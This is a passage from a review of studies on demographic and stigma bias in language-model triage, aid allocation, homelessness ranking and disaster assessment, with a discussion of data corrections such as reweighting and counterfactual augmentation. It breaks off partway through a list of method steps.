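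Young and Matthews cite an older figure of about 2.1%, which seems to be the sum of 1.3 and 0.8. These numbers should not be added, because they are estimates of the same contrast in different patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues also trained and tested a model on records from the Boston hospital, where the difference was 2.2 points. Young and Matthews describe the bias they found as substantially larger than the French result, but they compare a ratio with a percentage. On the same scale, DeepSeek's figure is 4.4 points and Gemini's is 1.7.

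The effect in Bordeaux is small, averaging 0.011 of a triage level, and the researchers say it is unlikely to matter to any individual patient. The study is valuable for its evidence on where the bias came from.

The best evidence is a comparison with a smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch, using only text from the hospital's training records. Both models gave a less urgent rating more often when a patient's sex was changed to female than when it was changed to male. The difference was 1.00 points in the hospital-only model and 1.12 in the fine-tuned one. For more urgent ratings, the corresponding differences were 0.37 and 1.01, and the smaller of these could be due to chance. The hospital-only model was not trained on web text, so the difference in its ratings can only have come from the hospital's records.

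The bias also varied with the sex of the nurse who had rated the patient, which was included in the model's input. When the nurse was female, changing the patient from a man to a woman produced a net loss of urgency of 1.6 points. When the nurse was male, the patient's sex made almost no difference. A stereotype from general web text would have no obvious reason to depend on the nurse's sex. However, male nurses had rated only about a fifth of the patients, so the model had less evidence about them, and the researchers do not claim to know why the nurses differed.

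The rewriting alone does not explain the shift. When the researchers changed only the notes, or only the sex field, the ratings moved in the same direction whichever sex the patient started with, probably because the record now contradicted itself. When they changed both, the ratings moved in opposite directions for men and women, which an effect of the editing alone would not produce.

A harder objection is that the paired test could show a bias the nurses did not have. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that real differences in how ill men and women are cannot explain the result, because each pair describes the same case. But the model learned from the ratings of nurses who had the patient in front of them, while it has only the notes. If men wait longer before coming in and so look worse than their notes suggest, the nurses would rightly rate them as more urgent, and the model would learn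 to add urgency for being male.

The study gives good evidence that the model learned the skew from the records, and weaker evidence that the skew in the records was unfair. Most audits offer less evidence than this. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the result depends on chance.

### Race, and race with sex

Lee and colleagues started with 205 patients from the Boston hospital and created 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups. After dropping incomplete records, they gave the remaining 2,280 cases to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for identical symptoms. Three of the models rated women as significantly more urgent than men, the opposite of DeepSeek's pattern in EQUITRIAGE. Two others, Gemini 2.0 Flash and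 o3-mini, showed no significant differences.

The paper's results only partly support its statement that white men were consistently the lowest priority. White men came last in two of the seven models and tied for last in a third. In the other four, the lowest priority went to American Indian, Black or Native Hawaiian men, or to American Indian patients of both sexes.

Larger studies have also found models giving disadvantaged groups more urgent ratings. Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, in 32 demographic versions. The study produced 1.7 million answers, and Young and Matthews call it the largest such audit of several models. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

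Groups of models working together show a similar pattern. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang, who arranged five models into 20 teams and gave them 120 real cases from the Boston hospital. In that account, the teams rated cases as more urgent when the patient was identified as Black than when race was unstated in 57 of 60 runs, and the other three showed no difference. Part of the effect could therefore be a reaction to any mention of race, as in the police dispatch audit.

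Human triage seems to err in the other direction. Young and Matthews cite a study of matched cases in which African American patients received less urgent ratings and waited longer than white patients. A model that simply copied American nurses would do the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training meant to make the models safe may have produced the opposite preference, though they could not test this on commercial models.

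A more urgent rating may leave a patient worse off if it leads to an invasive procedure or a psychiatric assessment they did not need.

Lee and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced bias, contrary to EQUITRIAGE. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.66 of a level to 0.23. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Lee and colleagues compared average ratings, in which random changes cancel out, while a flip rate counts every change. This doesn't explain all of it, because DeepSeek's net tilt also grew. The prompts differed too, since Lee and colleagues added detailed triage guidelines along with the request to reason. A hospital would have to test its own combination of model and prompt.

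### Details that stand in for a group

Removing a patient's sex and race leaves other clues in the record. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 such details about patients' backgrounds, each worded both positively and negatively. According to Young and Matthews, the study showed that proxies such as medication names and the phrasing of a complaint can trigger bias even when the group is never explicitly mentioned.

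The Boston part of the Bordeaux study gives some reason to think the problem is limited for sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records without the sex field or any gendered language and compared its ratings of real men and women. The average gap between them fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing, while agreement with the nurses rose slightly. If medications and other clues had revealed the patient's sex and affected the rating, some of the gap should have remained. But the researchers had already left out conditions that occur in only one sex, and they did not repeat the test in Bordeaux.

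In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues published an audit of ten open models that tested whether phrases about a child's circumstances changed the models' ratings. The phrases changed 41.2% of ratings from MedGemma-27B-IT, Google's large medical model, and 5.3% of ratings from the much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model's ratings more stable.

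The untuned Qwen2.5-7B's responses to housing fit the findings on disadvantaged groups. Adding that a child was homeless or had unstable housing made the rating more urgent in 15.6% of cases, and adding that the child had a stable home made it less urgent in 18.2%. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect. The fine-tuned model was most sensitive to a phrase about arriving during a busy night or weekend, which made the rating less urgent in 10.5% of cases, even though a crowded department does not make a child less ill.

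### Stigmatising labels and patients who got worse

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested models against patients' later outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, and Alexander (2026) summarises it in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. The researchers used records from Stanford and the Boston hospital to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Several models had to choose which patient to see first. The researchers ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail.

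With neutral records, the models did much better than chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. Adding just one detail to that patient's summary, that they were a frequent visitor to the emergency department, moved the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons and did harm in every model and dataset. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies instead moved the choice in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

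A sceptic could object that the labels may be informative. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill, a well-calibrated model should give them slightly lower priority. But the researchers attached the label to the patient who did get worse, so every time the label lowered that patient's priority, it would count as an error.

The study's comparison of wordings answers much of this objection. The researchers expressed the same idea neutrally, for example as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatising language. The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the two wordings convey the same facts, the language caused the difference. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) links the result to stigmas already associated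 with human assessments. The study did not trace the models' behaviour to particular training text, but doctors' and nurses' notes are a plausible source.

Aljohani and colleagues found no such effect in children. In both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, mentioning repeated visits lowered the urgency rating no more often than mentioning that the patient had had none. Their models rated one patient at a time, while the UT Southwestern models had to choose between two patients. Having to choose may make a small bias matter more, since the models cannot give both patients the same priority. Kondapally and colleagues found something similar when they showed models two dialects side by side.

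### How the models compare with nurses

Most of these studies evaluate models by their agreement with nurses, but nurses also disagree with one another. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite published agreement of 0.61 to 0.81 between human raters on structured triage scales. Their model reached 0.72 after training on ratings from the Bordeaux hospital. In EQUITRIAGE, Gemini-3-Flash reached 0.60 without such training.

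High agreement can mean that a model has learned the nurses' mistakes. Lee and colleagues had a second set of records, from Korea, in which experts had reviewed the ratings afterwards. The results for GPT-4o show that the choice of standard matters:

| Method | Agreement with Boston nurses | Agreement with reviewed Korean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Step by step, with guidelines | 0.39 | 0.60 |
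| Plain prompt with 40 similar past cases | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Step-by-step reasoning appeared to make the model much worse in Boston but made no difference in Korea. EQUITRIAGE found that such reasoning reduced accuracy, but some of the lost accuracy may therefore have been agreement with wrong ratings, though this cannot justify putting 93% of patients at level 1. Showing the model similar past cases worked best. In Boston, it reduced the share of patients the model rated as less urgent than the nurse did, from 31.8% to 14.3%. Those cases also reflect the local nurses' habits, and Lee and colleagues did not test the method for bias.

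Gemini rated too few patients in every group at level 1, the most urgent level. Nurses had put 16.8% of the EQUITRIAGE sample at level 1, but with the plain prompt Gemini put only 1.6% there and moved most of the others to level 2. Among patients whom nurses had rated level 1, it also gave the less urgent rating to the female version in 75 pairs and to the male version in 37. Treating men and women equally would not by itself make the model safe, because it could still underrate urgent patients of both sexes. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-4o underused level 1.

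Models do better when they only have to pick the sicker of two patients. Healthcare Dive reported that a general-purpose model chose the patient with the more urgent rating in 89% of pairs, about as well as a physician. Lee and colleagues point out that a study of this design relied on notes that staff wrote after triage, which a triage nurse would not have.

Only two of these audits used patient outcomes. Young and Matthews used hospital admission, which can miss a large bias, as the example above shows. Jarrett and colleagues used later deterioration, which is a much better measure of who needed to be seen first. The Bordeaux study and the audits by Lee and by Aljohani show that ratings changed, but not that any patient would have been harmed.

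Neither EQUITRIAGE nor those three audits gave nurses the same paired cases as the models, so they cannot show whether replacing a nurse's rating with a model's would increase or reduce bias. Guerra-Adames and colleagues propose having clinicians who do not know the patient's sex rate the cases again, which would give a fairer standard than the original ratings. A hospital could also show the female version of each case to one group of nurses and the male version to another, then compare the difference between the groups' ratings with the difference between the model's ratings of the two versions.

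## Dividing scarce aid

A patient whose need a triage model underestimates usually waits longer but still sees a doctor. When a charity or housing agency runs out of money, people ranked just below the cutoff may get nothing. A gap in scores that most auditors would call small can then greatly change who gets help.

### A small skew at a cutoff

Suppose 1,000 people apply for aid, 500 from each of two groups, and the groups need it equally. A model's scores form a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, but it scores everyone in the second group 0.2 standard deviations too low. The agency funds everyone who scores above a cutoff *t*, measured in standard deviations from the first group's average. The number of people it funds is then

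- first group: 500 × [1 − Φ(*t*)]
- second group: 500 × [1 − Φ(*t* + 0.2)]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The number of places determines *t*. With 100 places, it is about 1.19.

| Places | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 270 | 230 | 1.2 |
| 900 | 459 | 441 | 1.04 |

The second group loses the most places when half the applicants succeed, but its members' relative chances are worst when places are scarcest. When nearly everyone receives aid, the skew is visible among those turned away. With 900 places, they number 100, and 59 of them are from the second group.

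The average gap between groups can be a poor predictor of who gets selected when scores don't form a bell curve, and real scores often don't. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten models score résumés and essays, then simulated picking the top few. For essays, the average gap correlated strongly (0.89) with the gap in selection rates. For résumés, where the scores were lopsided and had more extreme values, the correlation was only 0.13, which could be due to chance. How often a member of one group outscored a member of the other, minus how often the reverse happened, correlated better, at 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. The models are old, but the statistical problem applies to any model whose scores are used with a cutoff.

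### Rating, ranking and splitting $10,000

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 short appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand after analysing about 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each claimant's name signalled one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. To avoid testing other associations with the names, Lukk chose ones that people in an earlier study had rated as similarly competent and hard-working.

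The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in the same sets. They rated minority claimants slightly higher than White claimants, by 0.09 of a point for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 of a position below White claimants, or about one position in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 of a position below, a difference that could be due to chance, and Black claimants ranked about the same as White claimants.

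So the bias changed direction with the task, though the reversal is statistically clear only for Asian claimants, and barely so for them. Lukk argues that differences in format could explain why earlier audits disagreed, sometimes about the same model, over whether language models favour or penalise minorities. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show which part of the format matters. The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them together, so the reversal could come from the switch from rating to ranking or from seeing several appeals at once.

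Lukk ran the other two tasks in two versions. In the transparent version, the appeals in a set were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the pairings so that each story appeared equally often for every group.

| Dividing $10,000 | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |
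| Equal splits when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |

Grok 4.20 was the main exception. It split the money equally in only about a third of the transparent sets that varied race. Some models even broke the rules of the ranking task by giving identical appeals the same rank.

The models may have split the aid equally because they recognised the transparent version as a test of bias. Equal splits could also be correct, because people with identical stories should get identical sums. Lukk responds that fairness should not depend on how obvious the comparison is, and the same models produced larger gaps when the stories differed.

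Part of that increase may be chance, however. The dollar figures average the size of each model's gaps regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. A model that splits everything equally has no random differences. The $121 therefore probably overstates the consistent part of the bias, and it does not show which groups lost money. With four claimants in each of those sets, $121 is about 5% of an equal share.

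### Judging who deserves help

The stated cause of the need mattered far more than race or gender. One group of rent appeals had five versions. In the first three, the claimant had been laid off after weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding better work, or had lost the job after missing shifts because of drinking. In the fourth, the claimant had also lost the job through drinking but had since started treatment and was 30 days sober. The fifth gave no cause.

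When all five versions competed for the $10,000, claimants with an outside cause received an average of $469 more than those who had made a poor choice, who in turn received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. The total gap of $1,160 is more than half of the $2,000 equal share. Claimants who were dealing with a stigmatised problem received an average of $795 more than those who were not. Grok 4.20 raised that average by giving them $3,508 more, while the other 13 models gave them about $586 more on average.

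These figures come from transparent sets, in which only the cause differed. In a sample of disguised sets, the median model gave just $165 more for an outside cause than for a poor choice, not far above the $121 gap for race. Cause still seems to matter more than race, but how much more depends heavily on how obvious the comparison is to the models.

The models' preferences match surveys of Western publics. People tend to judge claimants by their control over their situation, their attitude, their contributions, their need, and whether they belong to the same group as the person judging. Whether copying these views is a bias depends on what the agency wants the system to measure. If it wants to distribute money by need, the models are wrong, because the appeals in each set described much the same hardship and ended with the same plea.

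An agency could reasonably want to favor some claimants over others. Taxpayers and donors may be entitled to a say in how their money is spent, and someone in treatment may be more likely to keep a home. The likelihood of keeping a home could justify some of the extra money for claimants in recovery. It is harder to see how it justifies giving less to a worker who quit than to one who was laid off, when both face eviction.

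Pointing out that people do the same is a weak defence, because people also favour claimants from their own group. A developer who trains a model to ignore race but lets it keep penalising drinking has kept one human preference and rejected another, and the agency should make that choice openly.

The penalty can also create a gap between groups even if a model ignores names, and a test that swaps names would not detect that gap. Suppose 20% of one group's appeals mention a stigmatised cause, compared with 10% of another's, and all other appeals describe an outside cause. With a penalty of $1,160, the first group would receive an average of $116 less per person, nearly the size of the racial gap in the disguised test.

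The models plausibly learned these judgements from text about welfare and charity, and the larger models generally followed the human pattern more closely. But the people who rate replies in post-training probably share the same views, and Lukk could not separate the two sources. Lukk also had no human decisions on the same appeals, so the models may be harsher or more generous than people.

The prompt also affects the size of the penalty. The median gap in aid between hardship from an outside cause and hardship from a poor choice rose from $165 to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when it asked who was "most deserving of support". An agency could therefore make a model weigh blame more heavily by adding a criterion that sounds sensible.

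### Ranking homeless households

American housing agencies often rank homeless households by scoring their answers to a questionnaire. One such questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, asks where people sleep, how often they have been to the hospital and whether anyone has attacked them. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the answers of 1,584 households in St. Louis to two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking.

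Each model ranked the same households twice, and its two rankings often agreed only weakly. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement with the VI-SPDAT points ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT is not necessarily wrong. Critics have found racial bias in the tool, and it has since fallen out of favour. Its scores also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. When comparing a single adult who received intensive housing help with one who did not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the first higher about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the tool nor the models did much better than chance. The outcome also depended on which homes were free at the time, so no ranking could have predicted it well.

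The researchers also gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households that 458 online participants had judged in an earlier experiment. The models had to choose which household in each pair would get long-term housing with support and which would get a shelter bed. When they saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the higher-risk household for the housing, while the other seven favoured the lower-risk one. The participants had also been divided over which to favour. Under federal policy, agencies are supposed to consider vulnerability, so an agency that switched from one model to another with the opposite preference could have unintentionally reversed its policy.

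Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, returned to the St. Louis households with three small models and got far steadier rankings. One of the three was the same version of Llama as before:

| Households | Llama 3 8B, agreement between runs, 2025 | Llama 3 8B, agreement between runs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults (325) | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families (698) | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people (561) | 0.20 | 0.92 |

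The two columns use different statistics (Spearman's and Kendall's), but that can't explain such a large change. Since the model and the households were the same, the improvement must come from the method. The 2025 prompt was about whom to prioritise for housing. The new one was about who was more vulnerable, defined as more likely to need help again within two years, and included a request for a short reason. The researchers say that asking for a reason made the answers more consistent. They had also revised their prompts to improve consistency. The 2025 results therefore show how badly a model can do with a careless set-up, and are weaker evidence about what language models can do.

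An agreement of 0.88 means two runs put 94% of pairs in the same order. Families near the cutoff could still gain or lose a place depending on which run the agency used.

A ranking can also be stable while the choices behind it contradict one another. A model might prefer household A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers measured this with

consistency = 1 − (circular triples)/(largest possible number of circular triples)

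In large groups, this score is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of triples that are circular. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of triples circular and give a score of about zero. Llama scored 0.93 for single adults, or about one circular triple in 56. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.79 for families, or about one in 19, yet its rankings of families agreed most closely from run to run (agreement of 0.93). Combining thousands of choices into one ranking can hide contradictions among them. The three models showed much the same pattern when they ranked emergency patients.

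Neither consistency measure detects bias between groups. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always ranked one group too low could pass both tests. The 2026 study also did not compare its rankings with VI-SPDAT points or caseworkers' decisions, so the steadier rankings are not necessarily more accurate.

### When the prompt describes the person asking

A model can also rank claimants differently depending on who is using it. Companies that build tools on a language model usually write a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users cannot see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if information about the user appears there or in the user's message. They gave six commercial models 40 scenarios, including organ transplants, housing vouchers and disaster relief, each with four cases to rank. The prompts said that the person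 asking for the ranking, not any of the claimants, belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or union leaders.

Naming the user's group changed the rankings, and in five of the six models the change was larger when the group was named in the system prompt than in the user's message. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black. When the system prompt said so, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its answer in an imitation of African American speech.

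Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording differed as well. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could explain the imitation and perhaps the new ranking. A fair test would use the same wording in both places.

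The scenarios had no correct ranking, so a change in order does not show that any claimant was treated unfairly. But two caseworkers with the same list of families should get the same ranking, whatever information the software has about the caseworkers. An auditor who tests only the effect of claimants' names would miss rankings that change with the caseworker.

### Disaster relief and little-known places

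The best evidence on disaster relief concerns models that read satellite images. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models images from 43 disasters and asked whether the buildings were damaged. Half the images dated from before the disaster, when every building was intact. The researchers then repeated the question with one extra sentence naming a place:

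| Place named in the prompt | Damage reported, intact buildings | Damage reported, damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real place | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The prompt never mentioned a disaster. Naming the real place raised false alarms slightly more than correct detections, so it did not make the models better at telling damaged buildings from intact ones. The effect was even larger when the models could compare images from before and after the event, which should have made the place name less important. The effect also appears in recent models. With a single image, naming the place raised false alarms by 12.1 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol.

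The names also affected simulated rescue decisions. The models had one search team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name and the damaged site had the obscure name than when the names were swapped.

This bias probably comes from what the models learned from text. Chen and colleagues measured how much ten open models knew about each disaster without showing them any images. The better the models knew a disaster, the larger the effect of naming the place (a correlation of 0.46). When the prompt also gave the date, the correlation was 0.55. In open models, the effect disappeared for recent disasters that they did not recognise. This evidence is still correlational, since nobody retrained a model without the articles about a disaster. The number of times a disaster appears in web text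 was also a weaker predictor of the combined effect of place and date (0.24).

The study does not show that regions with little coverage in training text get less help. The researchers chose comparison places that had no famous disaster, which doesn't mean they are rarely mentioned. A large, peaceful city could appear in millions of documents and still qualify. The strongest effect was for southwestern Haiti, so the bias doesn't simply favour rich countries. The models also saw the obscure names attached to images of other places, which is an artificial test of how they would treat a real village after an earthquake.

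Other evidence on regions is weak. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked ten models 100 questions that forced them to choose between regions. Some, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, kept choosing even when told that the regions were equivalent. The questions did not involve dividing aid, and the study could not link the answers to training data.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. All four gave far less to pensions than the governments do, and more to housing and employment. The paper suggests that the models' allocations reflect public discussion rather than government spending. That may be right, but real budgets are not a correct standard for judging the models, because governments cannot easily cut pensions they have already promised. Much is also written about Spain and Germany, so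 the result does not show how models would treat regions with little coverage.

Researchers could test for this bias directly by choosing places that have similar disaster histories but appear at different rates in a model's training text, then giving the model identical damage reports from each. They could use models whose developers publish their training text, such as OLMo 2.

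## Rebalancing data and other corrections

A developer who adds records to an archive with wrong labels gets more wrong labels. One who relabels an archive that barely includes a group still has a model that barely knows the group. The choice of correction therefore depends on what is wrong with the data:

| Fault | What can repair it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from a group | More cases, or more weight on varied existing ones | Relabelling |
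| The wrong mix of contexts | Cases from the missing contexts | More cases from the same contexts |
| Labels that are wrong more often for one group | Relabelling, or independent outcomes | Weighting by group |
| Accurate records of the wrong quantity | A different outcome measure | Cleaning the records |
| A group marker that sways the answer | Swapped copies, or rewards for equal answers | A bigger archive with the same pattern |

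Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of measurements to help developers judge which faults a dataset has and whether a correction is likely to help. To measure proxies for group membership, they train a classifier to predict each person's group from the rest of the record. If its predictions are accurate, deleting the group field will probably achieve little. Label bias is harder to diagnose from the records alone, because a district whose emergencies go unrecorded can look like a safe one.

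### Making some records count for more

The most direct way to fix a shortage of training data is to collect more of what is missing. For a dialect, that means everyday conversations and real emergency calls rather than more song lyrics. Collection is slow, so developers often rebalance the records they already have.

Suppose a city has 9,500 records from one group and 500 from another, and wants the groups to count equally in training. The usual weight is

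weight = target share/share of the training data

- First group: 0.50/0.95 = 0.53
- Second group: 0.50/0.05 = 10

Training multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, so a mistake on one of the 500 records counts as much as the same mistake on 19 of the others.

Weights do not add information. A standard measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights) = 10,000²/(9,500 × 0.53² + 500 × 10²) ≈ 1,900

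An average over the weighted records is about as precise as an average over 1,900 equally weighted ones. Estimates for the second group alone still come from 500 people. If 10% of them had a real emergency, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%, with or without the weights.

The groups don't have to be weighted to equal shares. If the second group makes 20% of the city's calls and the city wants its data to match its callers, the weights are 0.84 for the first group and 4 for the second, and the effective sample size is about 6,800.

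*Resampling* changes the number of records instead of their weights. Including each of the 500 records 19 times has much the same effect as weighting, though a large model may memorise records repeated so often. Deleting 9,000 of the first group's records also balances the groups, but leaves only 1,000 records in total. If the 500 records all came from one neighbourhood, any of these methods would exaggerate that neighbourhood's peculiarities.

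The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the main remedies for language models, which include adding examples of underrepresented groups and balancing the groups. Both are easier with a dispatch archive than with pretraining text, because nobody has recorded which group each pretraining document concerns.

A developer can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of the model's error, so large groups dominate. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

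- ordinary training: minimise Σ *p*ᵍ × *L*ᵍ
- worst-group training: minimise the largest *L*ᵍ

Here *p*ᵍ is a group's share of the data and *L*ᵍ is its average loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.10 for the large group and 0.40 for the small one, and another has losses of 0.15 and 0.20. With shares of 95% and 5%, the average losses are 0.115 and 0.153, so ordinary training selects the first model, while worst-group training selects the second because its highest group loss is 0.20 rather than 0.40.

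*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this idea to patients grouped by which medical tests they had. It argues that the mix of tests in old records reflects past habits, which may change. *RobustDebias* (2026) adapts the idea to language models by treating sentences with gendered words as one group and sentences with religious terms as another.

However, worst-group training depends on accurate labels. A district whose emergencies often go unrecorded can look easier to predict, because there are fewer recorded emergencies for the model to miss. Training would then concentrate on the district with better records.

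### How weighting can shift errors onto a minority

Another form of weighting, which Kamiran and Calders developed in the early 2010s and which is still common, takes the outcome into account as well as the group:

weight = *P*(group) × *P*(outcome)/*P*(group and outcome)

With these weights, the outcome appears equally common in every group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested what this does when the groups' true rates differ. They simulated thousands of datasets in which every label was correct. In one setting, a minority made up a fifth of the people, and the condition the model had to detect was present in 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority.

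In that setting, the formula gives a weight of 0.79 to minority members with the condition and 1.07 to majority members with it. Both groups then appear to have the condition at a rate of 10.7%, so the model learns to underestimate the minority's risk. When the minority had the higher rate, weighting raised the minority's miss rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

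The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more minority cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction had worked. The same pattern appeared in six kinds of classifier, though none was a language model.

The same formula can help when the records understate a minority's rate. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Mothers from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to receive screening and treatment, so the records may show too few cases among them. The formula would give their recorded cases more weight, which would partly correct the error. A developer has to know something about the true rates to tell whether the weights will help or harm.

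### Repairing biased labels

Giving a whole group more weight cannot correct its labels, because the weight multiplies recorded emergencies and routine calls equally. The Kamiran and Calders formula would give both districts in the earlier example an emergency rate of 0.8%, still below the true 1.0%.

A developer who knew that 40% of a district's emergencies were mislabeled "routine" could count each correctly labeled one 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times. That would roughly restore the emergency rate, but the mislabeled calls would still be in the data. If they were mostly from people who speak little English, the model would still learn that such calls can wait. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) notes that corrections of this kind rely on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels.

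In a lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* trained a model on an increasingly biased record of the true outcome and applied several fairness methods to the same record. Accuracy against the true outcome fell as the bias grew, because nothing in the training revealed the error. The only two methods that reduced the harm were leaving out the borrower's group and forcing equal acceptance rates after training. Neither relied on the recorded outcome. However, the other information about borrowers in the example was unbiased, which an agency cannot take for granted.

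*Relabelling* means having people judge old cases again, ideally without knowing the person's group. This works only if the reviewers have better evidence than the original label provides. Reviewers who read a call-taker's notes will repeat any exaggeration in them, so a recording of the call is better evidence, even though a voice can reveal the caller's group.

When the records measure the wrong quantity, as the cost records did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the developer has to train the model on a different outcome.

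The best labels come from outcomes that past decisions did not influence. A blood test that a hospital gives to every patient is better than one that doctors order only when they suspect something. For dispatch, a city can follow up calls that staff marked routine, but this takes a lot of work. If 0.4% of those calls were real emergencies, following up 1,000 at random would find about four.

A cheaper plan would be to follow up every routine call that the model flags as doubtful and one in 20 of the rest. Each call sampled from the rest would get a weight of 20. Weighting works here because the city set the sampling rates and so knows how many calls each followed-up call represents.

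The rubric paper suggests a remedy for cases where collecting new outcome data is too expensive. Experts list criteria that bear on the true outcome, a language model scores each application on them, and predictions use those scores instead of the whole file. This leaves fewer irrelevant details through which a biased label can distort the predictions. The scores could introduce biases of their own, so they also need a paired test.

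### Copies with the group swapped

*Counterfactual data augmentation* makes copies of training cases that change the group markers but keep the label. Early work used it on programs that decide whom a pronoun refers to, and developers now use it to fine-tune language models. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) distinguishes a one-sided version, which replaces the original with the changed copy, from a two-sided version, which keeps both.

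Suppose an archive has 600 men and 400 women with similar chest pain, and nurses rated 60% of the men and 40% of the women urgent. After two-sided swapping, each sex has the same 1,000 cases, of which 360 + 160 = 520 are urgent, so the model learns a rate of 52% for both. If the correct rate was 60% for everyone, the women are better off, the men are worse off, and the model still rates too few patients urgent. Swapping removes the difference between the groups but doesn't show which group had the correct labels.

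Careless swapping also damages the text. The *FairLangProc* documentation has a short demonstration list that pairs "his" with "hers" and "priest" with "nun". A program that applied it mechanically would turn "his chest hurts" into "hers chest hurts". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses more careful rules. They turn "her" into "him" or "his" depending on the neighbouring words and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone, but they do not change names.

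Swapping the sex in a patient record can produce a grammatical but medically impossible case. For example, a record of a pregnant woman with bleeding becomes one of a pregnant man. Other errors are harder to spot. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but counts as mild anaemia in a man, so a copy that changes the sex from female to male but keeps the label "normal" teaches the model something false.

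A method from February 2026 tries to make swapped text more natural. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain swaps produce text unlike anything in pretraining, which can make a model worse at ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. A program swaps the gendered words.
2. A larger language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrites the sentence with more context.
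3. A filter discards the rewrites that most confuse the smaller model that needs correcting, for example the worst 30%.
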